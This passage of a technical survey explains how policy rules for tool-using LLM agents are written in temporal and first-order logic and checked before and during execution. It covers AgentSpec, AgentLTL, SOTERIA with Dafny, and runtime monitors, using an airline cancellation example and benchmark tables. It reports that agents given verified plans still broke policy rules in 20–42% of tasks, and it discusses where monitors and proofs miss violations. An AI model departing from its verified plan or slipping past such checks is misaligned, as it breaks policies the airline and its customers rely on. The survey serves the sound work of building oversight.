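Let `cancel` be true at a position where the agent cancels RES123, `unflown` where `check_no_flown` returns true for RES123, and `read` where the agent looks RES123 up. With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and → for "implies", the rules become:

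```
R1:  (¬cancel U unflown) ∨ G ¬cancel
R4:  G (cancel → F read)
```

R1 is "no cancellation until a successful check, or no cancellation at all". The second half is there because "until" requires a successful check at some point, and an agent that never cancels doesn't have to check anything. R4 is "at every position, if the agent cancels, it eventually reads the record".

On a finite trace, "eventually" (F) means by the end of the trace. In the trace "look up, check, cancel", the lookup at the start doesn't satisfy R4, because F refers only to the current position and later ones.

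LTL can express rules about order and follow-up concisely. Suppose that after a declined payment, the agent must not book until the customer supplies a new card. In LTL this rule needs one "until", while the first-order version must name three calls and compare their positions. But plain LTL has no variables, so the formulas above cover only RES123, and an airline would need another pair for every reservation. First-order notation can express "the same reservation" with a single equation, and it can also express value flow.

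Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, combine the two. Their language lets an LTL formula range over values found in the trace:

```
∀ r ∈ reservations.  G (cancel(r) → F read(r))
```

Software collects the reservation numbers, substitutes each one for r and checks the resulting formulas separately.

### AgentSpec's trigger rules

Developers may prefer a language closer to ordinary programming. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their main example, an agent about to transfer money must ask the user first unless the recipient is a verified family member. R1 and R4 could look like this:

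```
rule @check_flown
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !confirmed_unflown
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end

rule @read_back
trigger agent_finish
check
    cancelled_without_read_back
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The `check` part describes a violation, so the enforcement applies when every condition there is true. Leaving out the `!` in `@check_flown` would reverse the rule. The enforcement `llm_self_examine` reports the violation to the model and prompts it for a corrective action, such as the missing call. The alternatives are `stop`, which ends the task, `user_inspection`, which lets the user decide whether to proceed, and `invoke_action`, which runs a prepared action.

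AgentSpec has no operator for "before" or "eventually". Instead, the order of steps is checked inside `confirmed_unflown` and `cancelled_without_read_back`, Python functions that a developer or a model writes to search the trace. This makes the language flexible, but a program that checks plans in advance can't easily analyse arbitrary Python.

With hand-written rules, Wang and colleagues stopped over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent and every hazardous task in ten categories for a household robot. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that AgentSpec can block known risks but provide little evidence about risks that nobody has written a rule for.

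### AgentLTL's compliance score

AgentLTL can also block calls, but its main output is a score. Each constraint has a weight, and the score is

C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints)

Suppose R1 to R4 have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. An agent that skips the read-back then scores 0.9, and one that skips the flown check scores 0.6. Partial credit is useful for comparing or training models, but the airline can't tell from the score whether a cancellation was allowed, and the ranking depends on weights that someone has to choose.

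Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure with branches, loops and lists. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so a model could not rely on knowledge of the subject. The researchers compared no enforcement with two ways of blocking:

- **Block-and-warn** rejects a violating call once, but allows it if the model repeats it with the same arguments.
- **Soft-block** ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

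The order and answer columns below are for runs without enforcement.

| Model | Score, no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Order checks passed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
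| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 11.9% | 55.6% |

Block-and-warn raised the score for five of the seven models. Soft-block lowered the score for three, since a model can't correct a mistake after its run has ended. Every model scored lowest on order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order, so a test of final answers would miss most of its violations.

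Some of those violations may be harmless, because the researchers generated each task's constraints from one correct trace. In the RES123 plan, the agent can look up the reservation and check for flown flights in either order, but constraints taken from a single trace could treat one order as a violation.

The researchers also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples. On procedures of a kind absent from the training data, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy rose by the same 38.5 percentage points on familiar procedures with new tool names, which suggests that the model had not just memorised the names. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. It is unclear how much the compliance score contributed to these gains, because it made up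 only half of the training reward. The other half rewarded correct answers and similarity to the correct trace. The trained model still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branches.

The two languages suit different purposes:

| | AgentSpec | AgentLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | Python code that searches the trace | temporal operators |
| Same reservation | Python code | a variable that ranges over values in the trace |
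| Required follow-up | a rule that triggers when the agent finishes | "eventually", which software decides at the end |
| Result | an intervention | a score, with optional warnings or blocking |
| Best suited to | a few rules about risky actions | long procedures, comparison and training |

### From policy text to tested rules

A model can draft formulas from a policy in minutes, but someone has to make sure they mean the same thing as the text. A careful translation has three stages:

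1. A model reads the policy and the tool definitions and drafts the constraints.
2. A person goes through the policy clause by clause, compares each clause with its formula and adds any that are missing.
3. Software runs each formula on short example traces, some that should pass and some that should fail.

He and colleagues report doing the first two. They checked by hand that each rule that governs a change of state and that software can enforce from the trace had at least one formula. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline tasks, 33 for retail and 41 for office tasks. Each set took a few hours, mostly to read the policy and check the model's output. The review missed some errors, and the researchers had to correct some formulas and add others while auditing their experimental results. Such errors are more serious because the researchers also used the formulas to grade the agents.

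Example traces can expose mistakes that a reader overlooks. Suppose the model drafts R1 without the condition `k.rid = c.rid`:

```
∀ c: cancel_reservation. ∃ k: check_no_flown.
  k ≺ c ∧ k.result = true
```

The formula is valid, and software can check it on any trace. It even reads like the policy. Five short traces reveal the fault:

| Trace | Correct verdict | Verdict of the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
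| check RES123 (true), cancel RES123 | pass | pass |
| cancel RES123 | fail | fail |
| check RES123 (false), cancel RES123 | fail | fail |
| cancel RES123, check RES123 (true) | fail | fail |
| check RES456 (true), cancel RES123 | fail | **pass** |

Only the last trace distinguishes the two versions. A good way to find such traces is to change one detail of a correct trace, such as the reservation number, the result or the order.

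The tests also need traces that should pass. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a machine translation of an airline policy that went wrong over insurance. A customer with travel insurance may cancel for a covered reason, such as illness. In the translation, every cancellation needed a covered reason:

```
policy:      within_24h ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ business
               ∨ (insured ∧ covered_reason)

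translation: covered_reason ∧ (within_24h ∨ airline_cancelled
               ∨ business ∨ insured)
```

This simplified translation would stop a customer whose plans changed from cancelling a booking made 12 hours earlier. The recorded execution could not reveal this error, because a judge had labelled all three cancellation decisions as violations, leaving no permitted cancellation that the rule could wrongly forbid.

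The formula that He and colleagues list for the same clause has the opposite fault, because it allows any insured customer to cancel for any reason, although an example plan in their paper requires a health or weather reason. The list abbreviates some conditions, so the software may be stricter. As printed, the formula would also accept the business-class workaround if the agent looked up the reservation again between upgrading and cancelling it, because that lookup would show a business-class ticket.

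### How often models mistranslate

Dantas and colleagues treat translation as the main bottleneck in making agents verifiable, and their best-known evidence is the 24.8% to 34.2% accuracy in PDDL mentioned earlier. Those figures come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, who asked models to turn descriptions of simple planning tasks into PDDL problem files. They measured three things:

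- **Parseable:** the file follows PDDL's grammar.
- **Solvable:** some plan leads from the file's starting facts to its goal. GPT-4o achieved this in 94.4% of cases.
- **Correct:** the file describes the same problem as the reference file.

If the request is to cancel RES123, a file with the goal `(cancelled RES456)` could still pass the first two tests. It follows the grammar, and a planner can find a way to cancel RES456 if that reservation is eligible. Only comparing the file with the request shows that it names the wrong reservation. To compare files, Zuo and colleagues convert each one into a graph of objects and facts, add any goal facts that must be true anyway, and test whether the graphs match. Two files can therefore be equivalent even if they state the goal differently.

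GPT-4o scored 24.8%, partly because the models kept adding object types to two of the three domains, which had none. They had probably seen typed versions in training. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this error, so the score does not mean that GPT-4o misunderstood three-quarters of the descriptions.

Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested several on 60 *Planetarium* problems and allowed up to two repairs after feedback. The table shows these models' results without a worked example in the prompt, alongside the original result for GPT-4o.

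| Model | Parseable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024, no repairs) | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The repairs explain little of this improvement, since GPT-5.5 had the same 93.2% before any repair and Opus 4.7 already had 96.7%. The 24.8% to 34.2% range is therefore out of date for small problems with explicit descriptions. The picture is less clear for problems with numbers and durations. The two newer models reproduced the reference file in only 7% to 25% of those cases, but a file can differ from the reference and still be correct.

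LLMs can also translate goals written in everyday language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six models on goals written by video game testers. Each model translated more than 92% of them correctly, and the errors came from ambiguous wording and from things the game's PDDL model could not express.

None of these tests covers policies, which contain exceptions, alternatives and references to other clauses. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, nearly everything the rules stopped was dangerous (95.56% precision), but they missed about 29% of the dangerous cases (70.96% recall). The model is old, and a current one might miss fewer.

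A second model can help with the review, but its reliability varies. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 translations by hand, they agreed with their model reviewer on only 13. It had accepted three wrong translations and rejected eight correct ones. A model judge did better in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tested translations of mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. One agent's translations compiled in 87.2% of cases but were faithful in only 57.7%, and the judge agreed with human reviewers 91.5% of the time. For two newer translators, though, only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections identified real translation errors. As translators improve, more of the reviewer's objections will be false alarms, so a person has to decide which ones are valid.

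### Clauses that resist translation

A clause such as "Be reasonable when offering compensation" can't become a formula as written because it specifies no amount, order or tool. By contrast, the airline policy in He and colleagues' tests sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, amounts that software can check directly.

An airline could replace the word "reasonable" in its written policy with a cap of 50 dollars. Software would then block a 60-dollar payment to a family stranded overnight and allow 50 dollars for a five-minute delay. The cap is a new policy, so the people responsible for the old one should approve it, not whoever writes the formulas.

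If the airline wants to keep the judgment, it can send each case to staff or ask a model. AgentLTL allows custom true-or-false tests inside a formula, so a developer could write `G (compensate → reasonable)` and have a model decide what is reasonable. The result is then only as reliable as the model's answer, even though the formula is exact.

Other clauses concern things the trace doesn't record, such as whether the agent was polite or explained the fare rules accurately. The airline should keep a list of the clauses that have no formula. Otherwise its staff may take "no violations" to mean the agent followed the whole policy, when software has checked only part of it.

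## Checking the plan before any tool runs

With a readable plan and written constraints, software can look for violations before any tool touches RES123. The checks range from looking up each tool's name in the catalogue to proving that no possible tool result leads to a violation. Stronger checks find more faults, but someone has to supply more information about the tools and the rules.

The examples use the state machine shown earlier, with a `read_back` state added after the cancellation to satisfy R4. Three faulty versions differ from it in small ways:

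| Plan | Calls `check_no_flown`? | Guard for cancelling | Guard for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | `unflown and hours <= 24` | `else` |
| Missing check | no | `hours <= 24` | `else` |
| Ignored result | yes | `hours <= 24` | `else` |
| Gap at 24 | yes | `unflown and hours < 24` | `not unflown or hours > 24` |

The missing-check plan breaks R1 whenever it cancels. The ignored-result plan breaks R1 only if the customer has already flown. The gap plan never breaks a rule, but the agent gets stuck if the booking is exactly 24 hours old.

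### Names, types and inputs

The cheapest checks, for unknown tool names and invalid arguments, only compare each step with the tool catalogue.

To find circular dependencies, software repeatedly removes every step whose dependencies it has already removed. In the JSON plan for RES123, it removes steps 1 and 2 first, then step 3, then step 4. If step 1 needed step 4, it could remove only step 2, and the remaining three steps would contain the circular dependency.

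Software must also confirm that each input to a step comes from an earlier step. If the plan is a simple list, the software can keep a running set of the values produced so far. If the plan has branches, a value counts as available only if every route to the step produces it. For example, a refund step that uses the cancellation's confirmation number would fail this check if one route to the refund skipped the cancellation.

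*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) calls this kind of test a gate, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same verdict for the same input, without calling a model. The paper points out that a gate passes any error its test does not express. All three faulty plans pass the gates above because they name real tools, supply valid arguments and use no value before it is available.

### The shape of the plan

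The next set of checks treats the plan as a graph and looks at its routes. AgentProof, the tool that extracts graphs from LangGraph and similar frameworks, works this way. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, define six tests:

- A route leads from the start to every exit.
- Every step the agent can reach has a route to some exit.
- No step other than an exit is a dead end.
- Every arrow out of a branching step has a condition.
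- The graph contains a human approval step, if the policy requires one.
- Every tool step lists its tools.

When a test fails, AgentProof returns a witness trace, a route that shows the fault. In one example, an email agent sorts messages into urgent and normal, but the developer forgot to connect the normal drafts to the sending step. The witness trace runs from the start to the draft and stops there. Running the agent would reveal the missing connection only if someone sent it a normal email.

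A stricter version of the approval test checks whether the agent can reach a sensitive tool without human approval. The software deletes all the approval steps and searches the remaining graph for a route to the tool. It can test R1 the same way by deleting `check_no_flown` instead. The missing-check plan has no such step to delete, so the route to the cancellation remains and the plan fails. In the ignored-result plan, the deletion cuts the only route, so the plan passes even though it never uses the result of the check. The gap plan also passes, since `decide` has two arrows leading out of it.

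AgentProof also accepts rules about order, written in a small temporal language. It turns each rule into an automaton, a machine with a few states that record how far the rule has progressed, and searches every combination of plan step and automaton state. R4 would be written as "`cancel_reservation`, then eventually `get_reservation`". But Xavier and colleagues define this pattern so that a plan violates it only if a second cancellation comes before the lookup, so a plan that cancels once and ends without reading the record back would pass.

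Because the search ignores guards, it can also raise false alarms. Suppose a plan tests `hours <= 24` before cancelling and again before refunding. The graph contains a route that skips the cancellation and still pays the refund, although no booking could fail the first test and pass the second. The advantage of ignoring guards is that the search covers every route a real run could take, so it can't miss a violation of the rule as the automaton expresses it.

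The six checks are fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps. The 18 workflows in the study had only 5 to 12 steps each. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows themselves and included defects on purpose to see whether the tool would find them, so the defect rates reported earlier, 27% for structure and 55% for missing human approval, are not estimates of how often real agents have these faults.

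### Simulating the plan

Classical planners come with plan validators, which simulate a plan using a model of the world. A validator starts from a set of known facts. For each step in order, it checks that the current facts satisfy the preconditions, then updates the facts using the step's delete and add lists. After the last step, it checks that the facts satisfy the goal.

Take a plan that refunds RES123 and then cancels it:

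```
facts:   Active(RES123), Unflown(RES123), Paid(RES123, 240)
step 1:  refund(RES123)   needs Cancelled(RES123)
result:  rejected at step 1
```

With the steps swapped, the cancellation adds `Cancelled(RES123)`, the refund's precondition holds, and the plan reaches its goal.

A faulty validator could accept a bad plan, so researchers have also verified validators. According to *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), Abdulaziz and Lammich defined the meaning of a STRIPS-like part of PDDL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in 2018 and derived a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

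The drawback of simulation is that a developer has to make up the tool results, because the airline's agent doesn't know the age of the booking when it writes the plan. With a booking that is 12 hours old and unflown, the ignored-result plan and the gap plan both behave correctly. To expose their faults, the developer needs six cases: flown and unflown, each with an age below, at and above 24 hours. Six cases are manageable, but each new condition multiplies the number, and a developer can easily forget the case of exactly 24 hours.

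### Model checking

A model checker generates the cases itself. It explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a formula holds. If the formula fails, the checker returns a run that breaks it. For the RES123 plan, a state is a position in the plan and the values of its variables. If `hours` can be any whole number from 0 to 48, the checker has 98 combinations of booking age and flown status to consider at `decide`. It would find that the ignored-result plan lets through a customer who has flown, and that the gap plan has no next step for an unflown booking exactly 24 hours old.

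Someone has to describe the plan in the checker's language. *VeriPlan* (2025) presents a tool that has GPT-4 do this, so that people with no training in logic can use it. The user describes a task, such as scheduling a week of meetings. GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts the rules from the request, using a template with six categories of temporal constraint. It then translates the rules back into ordinary language, and the user ticks the correct ones. GPT-4 also translates the plan into the checkers' language, and the model checkers PRISM and Storm test it against the rules. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

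The user can also set each rule's strictness with a slider. The software checks a random sample of the rules, and those with a low setting are less likely to be included. This may suit a preference for morning meetings, but an airline couldn't let software skip R1 at random.

The template shows why people need to check the rules. Its example of a strict order is that nobody may brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed, which it writes as:

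```
G (¬brownMeatballs U mixingMeatballIngredients)
```

With the G in front, the "until" must hold at every moment, including during browning. If `mixingMeatballIngredients` is true only during the mixing, the formula forbids browning at any other time and so rejects the correct recipe. The LTL version of R1 avoids this problem because its "until" has no G in front.

Twelve people each tried the tool in two scenarios, with and without its various features. They rated the full version higher than plain GPT-4 for performance (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but not significantly higher for ease of use. When they could not review the translated rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they couldn't fix them. The ratings reflect participants' impressions of the plans, and the study did not report how many plans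 were correct.

VeriPlan's plans are flat sequences without branches, as He and colleagues note. VeriPlan could therefore check the order of the RES123 calls but not the 24-hour guard.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a model does the translation. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 valid and invalid plans from a planning benchmark. In one setup, the model translated the plan and its goal for the model checker NuSMV, and in the other it judged directly whether the plan was valid.

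| Model | Method | Correct verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | direct judgment | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | translation and NuSMV | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgment | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | translation and NuSMV | 95.9% | 6.9% |

The "correct verdicts" column leaves out cases with no verdict because NuSMV could not read the translation. Counting them as failures would lower GPT-5's 95.9% to about 89%. Some of GPT-5's translations also passed the check without fully matching the original plan. NuSMV's search is exact, but it covers only the translation, so a translation error can produce a definite verdict about a different plan.

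### Symbolic states in SOTERIA

SOTERIA avoids that translation because the model writes the plan directly in a language that ordinary software can convert for a prover. It also attaches a condition to each state of the plan, instead of trying values of `hours` one at a time. This condition, called the symbolic state and written Σ, must be true whenever the agent reaches that state, whatever the tools have returned.

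Software calculates Σ by following the transitions from the start. For a transition with guard g, the rule is

Σ at the next state = Σ at this state ∧ g ∧ what the action adds

A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, and an assignment such as `fee = 20` adds that equation. For the correct plan, this gives:

| State | What Σ adds on arrival |
|---|---|
| `look_up` | nothing beyond the types of the inputs |
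| `flown_check` | `resv` is the record of reservation `rid` |
| `age_check` | `unflown` is true or false, and is the answer for `rid` |
| `decide` | `hours` is the time from `resv.booked_at` to `now` |
| `do_cancel` | `unflown` is true and `hours` is at most 24 |
| `refuse` | `unflown` is false or `hours` is over 24 |

If several transitions lead to the same state, software joins their conditions with "or". If the plan could also reach `do_cancel` with a business-class ticket of any age, Σ would contain "`hours` is at most 24 or the cabin is business", and the verifier could no longer assume that the booking was recent.

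### Preconditions and progress

Each tool call creates a proof obligation, a statement that the verifier must prove before it accepts the plan. For a call to tool a with arguments v, the obligation is

Σ ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

In other words, the precondition must hold whenever the agent can reach this call. Suppose the postcondition of `get_reservation` guarantees a fare of at least 0, while the precondition of `refund` requires an amount above 0. A plan that refunds `resv.amount_paid` then fails the check because the fare can be 0, for example if the customer paid entirely with loyalty points. Adding the guard `resv.amount_paid > 0` before the refund fixes the plan.

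Two more checks make sure the agent can always move forward:

- **Reachability.** Some set of values must satisfy Σ at every state before the end. If a plan tests `hours <= 24` and then, inside that branch, has a state for `hours > 24`, no booking can ever reach it. The dead state does no harm by itself, but it usually means that the model misunderstood something.
- **Guard feasibility.** At every state with guards g₁ to gₙ, Σ must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so at least one guard is true for any values that can occur there.

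### From constraints to assertions

Σ describes the current values of variables, but R1 is about which calls came earlier. SOTERIA therefore adds extra records called ghost state, which exist only during verification and never affect the real run. They have three parts:

- A step counter goes up by one after every action.
- A call log for each tool named in a constraint records the step, arguments and result of every call.
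- A provenance map lists, for each variable, the tools whose results its current value came from.

Along the cancelling route of the correct plan, the records build up like this:

| State | Step | Call | Provenance recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up` | 0 | `get_reservation(RES123)` | `resv`: `get_reservation` |
| `flown_check` | 1 | `check_no_flown(RES123)` | `unflown`: `check_no_flown` |
| `age_check` | 2 | `hours_difference(resv.booked_at, now)` | `hours`: `hours_difference` |
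| `do_cancel` | 3 | `cancel_reservation(RES123)` | `result`: `cancel_reservation` |
| `read_back` | 4 | `get_reservation(RES123)` | `after`: `get_reservation` |

Each constraint becomes an assertion about these records. "For every call" becomes "for every entry in the log", "happens before" becomes a comparison of step numbers, and "derives from" becomes a lookup in the provenance map. With simplified names, R1 reads:

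```
assert forall i :: 0 <= i < |cancel_log| ==>
  exists j :: 0 <= j < |check_log|
    && check_log[j].step < cancel_log[i].step
    && check_log[j].rid == cancel_log[i].rid
    && check_log[j].result == true;
```

The bars give the number of entries in a log. SOTERIA places the assertions at every state where the plan can end, including `refuse`. When the plan ends at `refuse`, `cancel_log` is empty, so R1 holds automatically.

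Checking at the end also works for liveness rules. The logs are complete by then, so R4 only requires a `get_reservation` entry with a higher step number than the cancellation. The entry at step 4 meets this requirement. Without the `read_back` state, the only lookup would be at step 0, and the plan would fail the check.

For R3, the provenance map follows a value through assignments. After `amount = resv.amount_paid`, `amount` has the tag `get_reservation`. If a later line sets `amount = 240`, the tag disappears and the refund fails R3. But tags don't pass through tools. If the plan sent the fare through a currency converter, the result would have only the converter's tag, and the verifier would reject a legitimate refund until someone widened R3.

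SOTERIA passes all of this to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny uses Z3, a solver that searches for values that would make an assertion false. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the assertion holds for every tool result that fits the contracts.

### Diagnosing and repairing the faulty plans

When a plan fails a check, the model receives the error and advice for that type of mistake, then writes a new version. It can retry up to eight times. The messages below are simplified examples of what it might receive.

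For the missing-check plan:

```
R1 fails at "finished":
  cancel_log has 1 entry, check_log has 0
```

The assertion needs an entry in `check_log` for every cancellation, and an empty log can't supply one. The obvious repair is to add a `flown_check` state before the cancellation. But if the model does only that and leaves the guard alone, it has written the ignored-result plan:

```
R1 fails at "finished":
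  check_log[0].result may be false
  example: unflown = false, hours = 12
```

The log now has an entry with the right reservation and an earlier step number. Only the last line of the assertion fails, because nothing in Σ at `do_cancel` rules out a false answer. Changing the guard to `unflown and hours <= 24` adds the missing fact to Σ, so R1 passes.

The gap plan satisfies R1 to R4 and fails on progress instead:

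```
no guard is true at "decide":
  example: unflown = true, hours = 24
```

The gap has two easy repairs. Changing `< 24` to `<= 24` is correct because it lets the agent cancel at exactly 24 hours, as R2 allows. Replacing the refusing guard with `else` also closes the gap, but it is wrong because the agent then refuses a customer who is entitled to cancel. Both versions pass the progress checks and all four rules, since R2 limits when the agent may cancel but doesn't require it to. To rule out the second repair, the plan needs the postcondition mentioned earlier, which allows a refusal only when the policy forbids cancellation.

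### Building plans from verified parts

Long plans give a model more chances to make such mistakes. SOTERIA's ready-made sub-plans reduce the risk because they have already passed verification. The parent plan treats a sub-plan like a tool. The verifier proves that the sub-plan's precondition holds when the parent calls it, then relies on the sub-plan's postcondition without checking its steps again. A "cancel and refund" plan needs only a few states of its own, because the flown check and the age calculation are inside the cancellation sub-plan.

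However, the parent's verification can't check individual calls inside its sub-plans. If a rule links the two parts, such as "never refund an active reservation", developers have to express it in the parts' contracts. For example, the refund sub-plan could require a cancelled reservation as its precondition.

The pass rates given earlier come from an experiment by He and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote a plan for an airline task at each turn of the conversation. The plans were shorter with sub-plans, too:

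| | Without sub-plans | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median plan size | 11 states | 8 states |
| Verified at the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Verified within eight retries | 38 of 60 turns | 65 of 68 turns |

Sub-plans also made failed plans easier to repair. Of the plans that failed at first, retries fixed 32 of 35 with sub-plans but only 24 of 46 without them. Plans without sub-plans usually failed because they broke a constraint, and fixing that often required a new design. With sub-plans, the remaining errors were mostly syntax errors, which the model could fix one by one. The two groups came from different conversations, so some turns may have been harder than others.

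### Asking a second model to review the plan

Many developers prefer to have another model check the plan, since this takes a prompt instead of contracts and formulas. Early results were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model reviewed 100 plans for stacking blocks, and the classical validator VAL supplied the correct verdicts. The model approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance collapsed when a model checked its own answers and improved when a sound external verifier checked them. Because of such results, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed that models suggest plans and external critics check them.

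Later models review plans much better. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had four models look for unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions in records of people doing simulated household tasks. In a single pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the errors, and 85% to 100% of the errors they reported were real. A simple rule-based program found only 22%. The models tended to miss cases where someone picked up an object long before it was needed, and they sometimes flagged a sensible second use of the same plate as an error.

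In a second experiment, a planning model revised the sequence in response to the reviewer's objections until there were none left or five rounds had passed. With the best pairing, the reviewer found 90% of the errors. But DeepSeek-R1 found between 62% and 68% over several rounds, no better than its 68% in a single pass. Within three rounds, the reviewer had no more objections to 96.5% of sequences, but these could still contain errors it had overlooked.

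A weak model can also be too strict when it reviews plans. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, which used an 8-billion-parameter model on five questions, the model that judged plans rejected the plan for every question. Free deterministic gates on tool results and final answers produced eight of the nine corrections in the study.

GPT-5 was 99.6% accurate in the test by Ramani and colleagues, far better than these other reviewers and better than its own score with NuSMV. Even so, about 0.35% of the plans it approved were invalid. At that rate, an airline's agent with 10,000 approved plans a day would carry out about 35 invalid ones. The rate might not hold there, since it comes from short benchmark plans with clearly stated rules.

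A high score is an average over past plans, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. A reviewer may miss the same mistake every time, such as a wrong guard at exactly 24 hours, and then asking it again won't help. Dantas and colleagues class review by a model as a heuristic method with no formal soundness guarantee. A reviewer is still useful for questions that can't be written as a formula, such as whether the plan seems to fit the request. It can object to a plan that passed the other checks, but its approval shouldn't override a failed proof.

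### What a proof assumes

A proof covers the next plan only if its assumptions are true. The most important assumption is that tools behave as their contracts describe. Suppose the contract for `hours_difference` specifies the exact elapsed time, but the tool rounds down to whole hours. For a booking made 24 hours and 50 minutes ago, the tool returns 24. Every assertion still holds, but the agent cancels a booking that R2 protects.

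The constraints must also be right. With the faulty version of R1 that omits the reservation number, Dafny would verify a plan that checks RES456 and cancels RES123. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, since a successful proof can make people trust a rule that nobody meant to write. The same danger applies when a plan depends on a model's answer, such as which flights to book. The proof assumes that the answer meets the stated condition, so software has to test the answer during the run.

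SOTERIA also requires plans to have no loops. Proving a loop correct normally takes an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass, and someone would have to supply it. A developer who wants the agent to try a payment up to three times can write each attempt as a separate state.

Finally, Z3 may not finish in time, because some formulas are too hard for it to settle quickly. He and colleagues allowed 10 seconds per state. A timeout leaves the plan unproved but doesn't show that it is wrong. If the retries run out, SOTERIA's usual mode goes ahead with the best partly verified plan, warns the model about the unproved constraints and relies on the runtime monitor to block violations. Its strict mode runs only fully verified plans.

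Even if every assumption holds, the plan can pursue the wrong goal. If the model misreads the request and sets `rid` to RES456, the plan can look up that reservation, check it for flown flights, calculate its age, cancel it and read it back. All four rules hold for RES456, so the proof succeeds. A plan that looks up RES123 and always refuses the request also passes. The verifier doesn't receive the customer's message as input, so the agent still needs a goal test and the customer's confirmation.

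## Checking state at each step while the plan runs

A plan for RES123 can pass every check and still go wrong once tools start running. The model may depart from the plan, a tool may not do what its contract describes, or the world may change after the agent observes it.

Agents often depart from their plans. He and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks in which agents had plans from SOTERIA's verifier but no software monitored the run. GPT-5.4-mini broke at least one rule in 20% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. Some of the plans may have been only partly verified, but nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed in the sub-plan experiment, so departures from the plan probably explain most of its violations.

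A runtime monitor is software that checks each proposed tool call against the trace so far and can block the call. It handles departures from the plan well and catches some broken contracts, but changes in the outside world are harder to detect.

### The monitor's algorithm

SOTERIA's monitor works roughly like this:

```
def handle(call):
    if not precondition(call):
        return block("precondition failed")

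    tentative = trace + [(call.tool, call.args, UNKNOWN)]
    for rule in safety_rules[call.tool]:
        if not holds(rule, tentative):
            return block(rule)

    result = run(call)
    trace.append((call.tool, call.args, result))
    recheck_rules_that_depend_on(result)
    if not postcondition(call, result):
        abort()
    return result

def finish():
    return [rule for rule in all_rules if not holds(rule, trace)]
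```

The monitor has to check each call before the tool runs, so it adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace with the result left blank. If this copy breaks a safety rule, the monitor blocks the call and leaves the real trace unchanged. If a blocked cancellation stayed in the real trace, it would count as a violation of R1 for the rest of the run.

Some rules depend on the result of the call they restrict. Suppose the agent may read only the logged-in customer's reservations. Before `get_reservation(RES456)` runs, the trace may not show who owns RES456. The monitor can then test the rule only after the lookup, which is too late to prevent the read. The software could still withhold the record from the model.

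A failed postcondition ends the run. For example, if `cancel_reservation` returns a record whose status is still "active", the tool's contract was wrong, so the proof of the plan, which relied on that contract, no longer holds.

Liveness rules such as R4 wait until `finish`.

These checks don't need a solver, because every value in the trace is known and the monitor only has to search a short list and compare entries. An index maps each tool to the rules that mention it, so a lookup doesn't trigger the rules about baggage. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. He and colleagues attribute the shorter time to early blocking, which keeps the agent from taking long detours after a wrong call.

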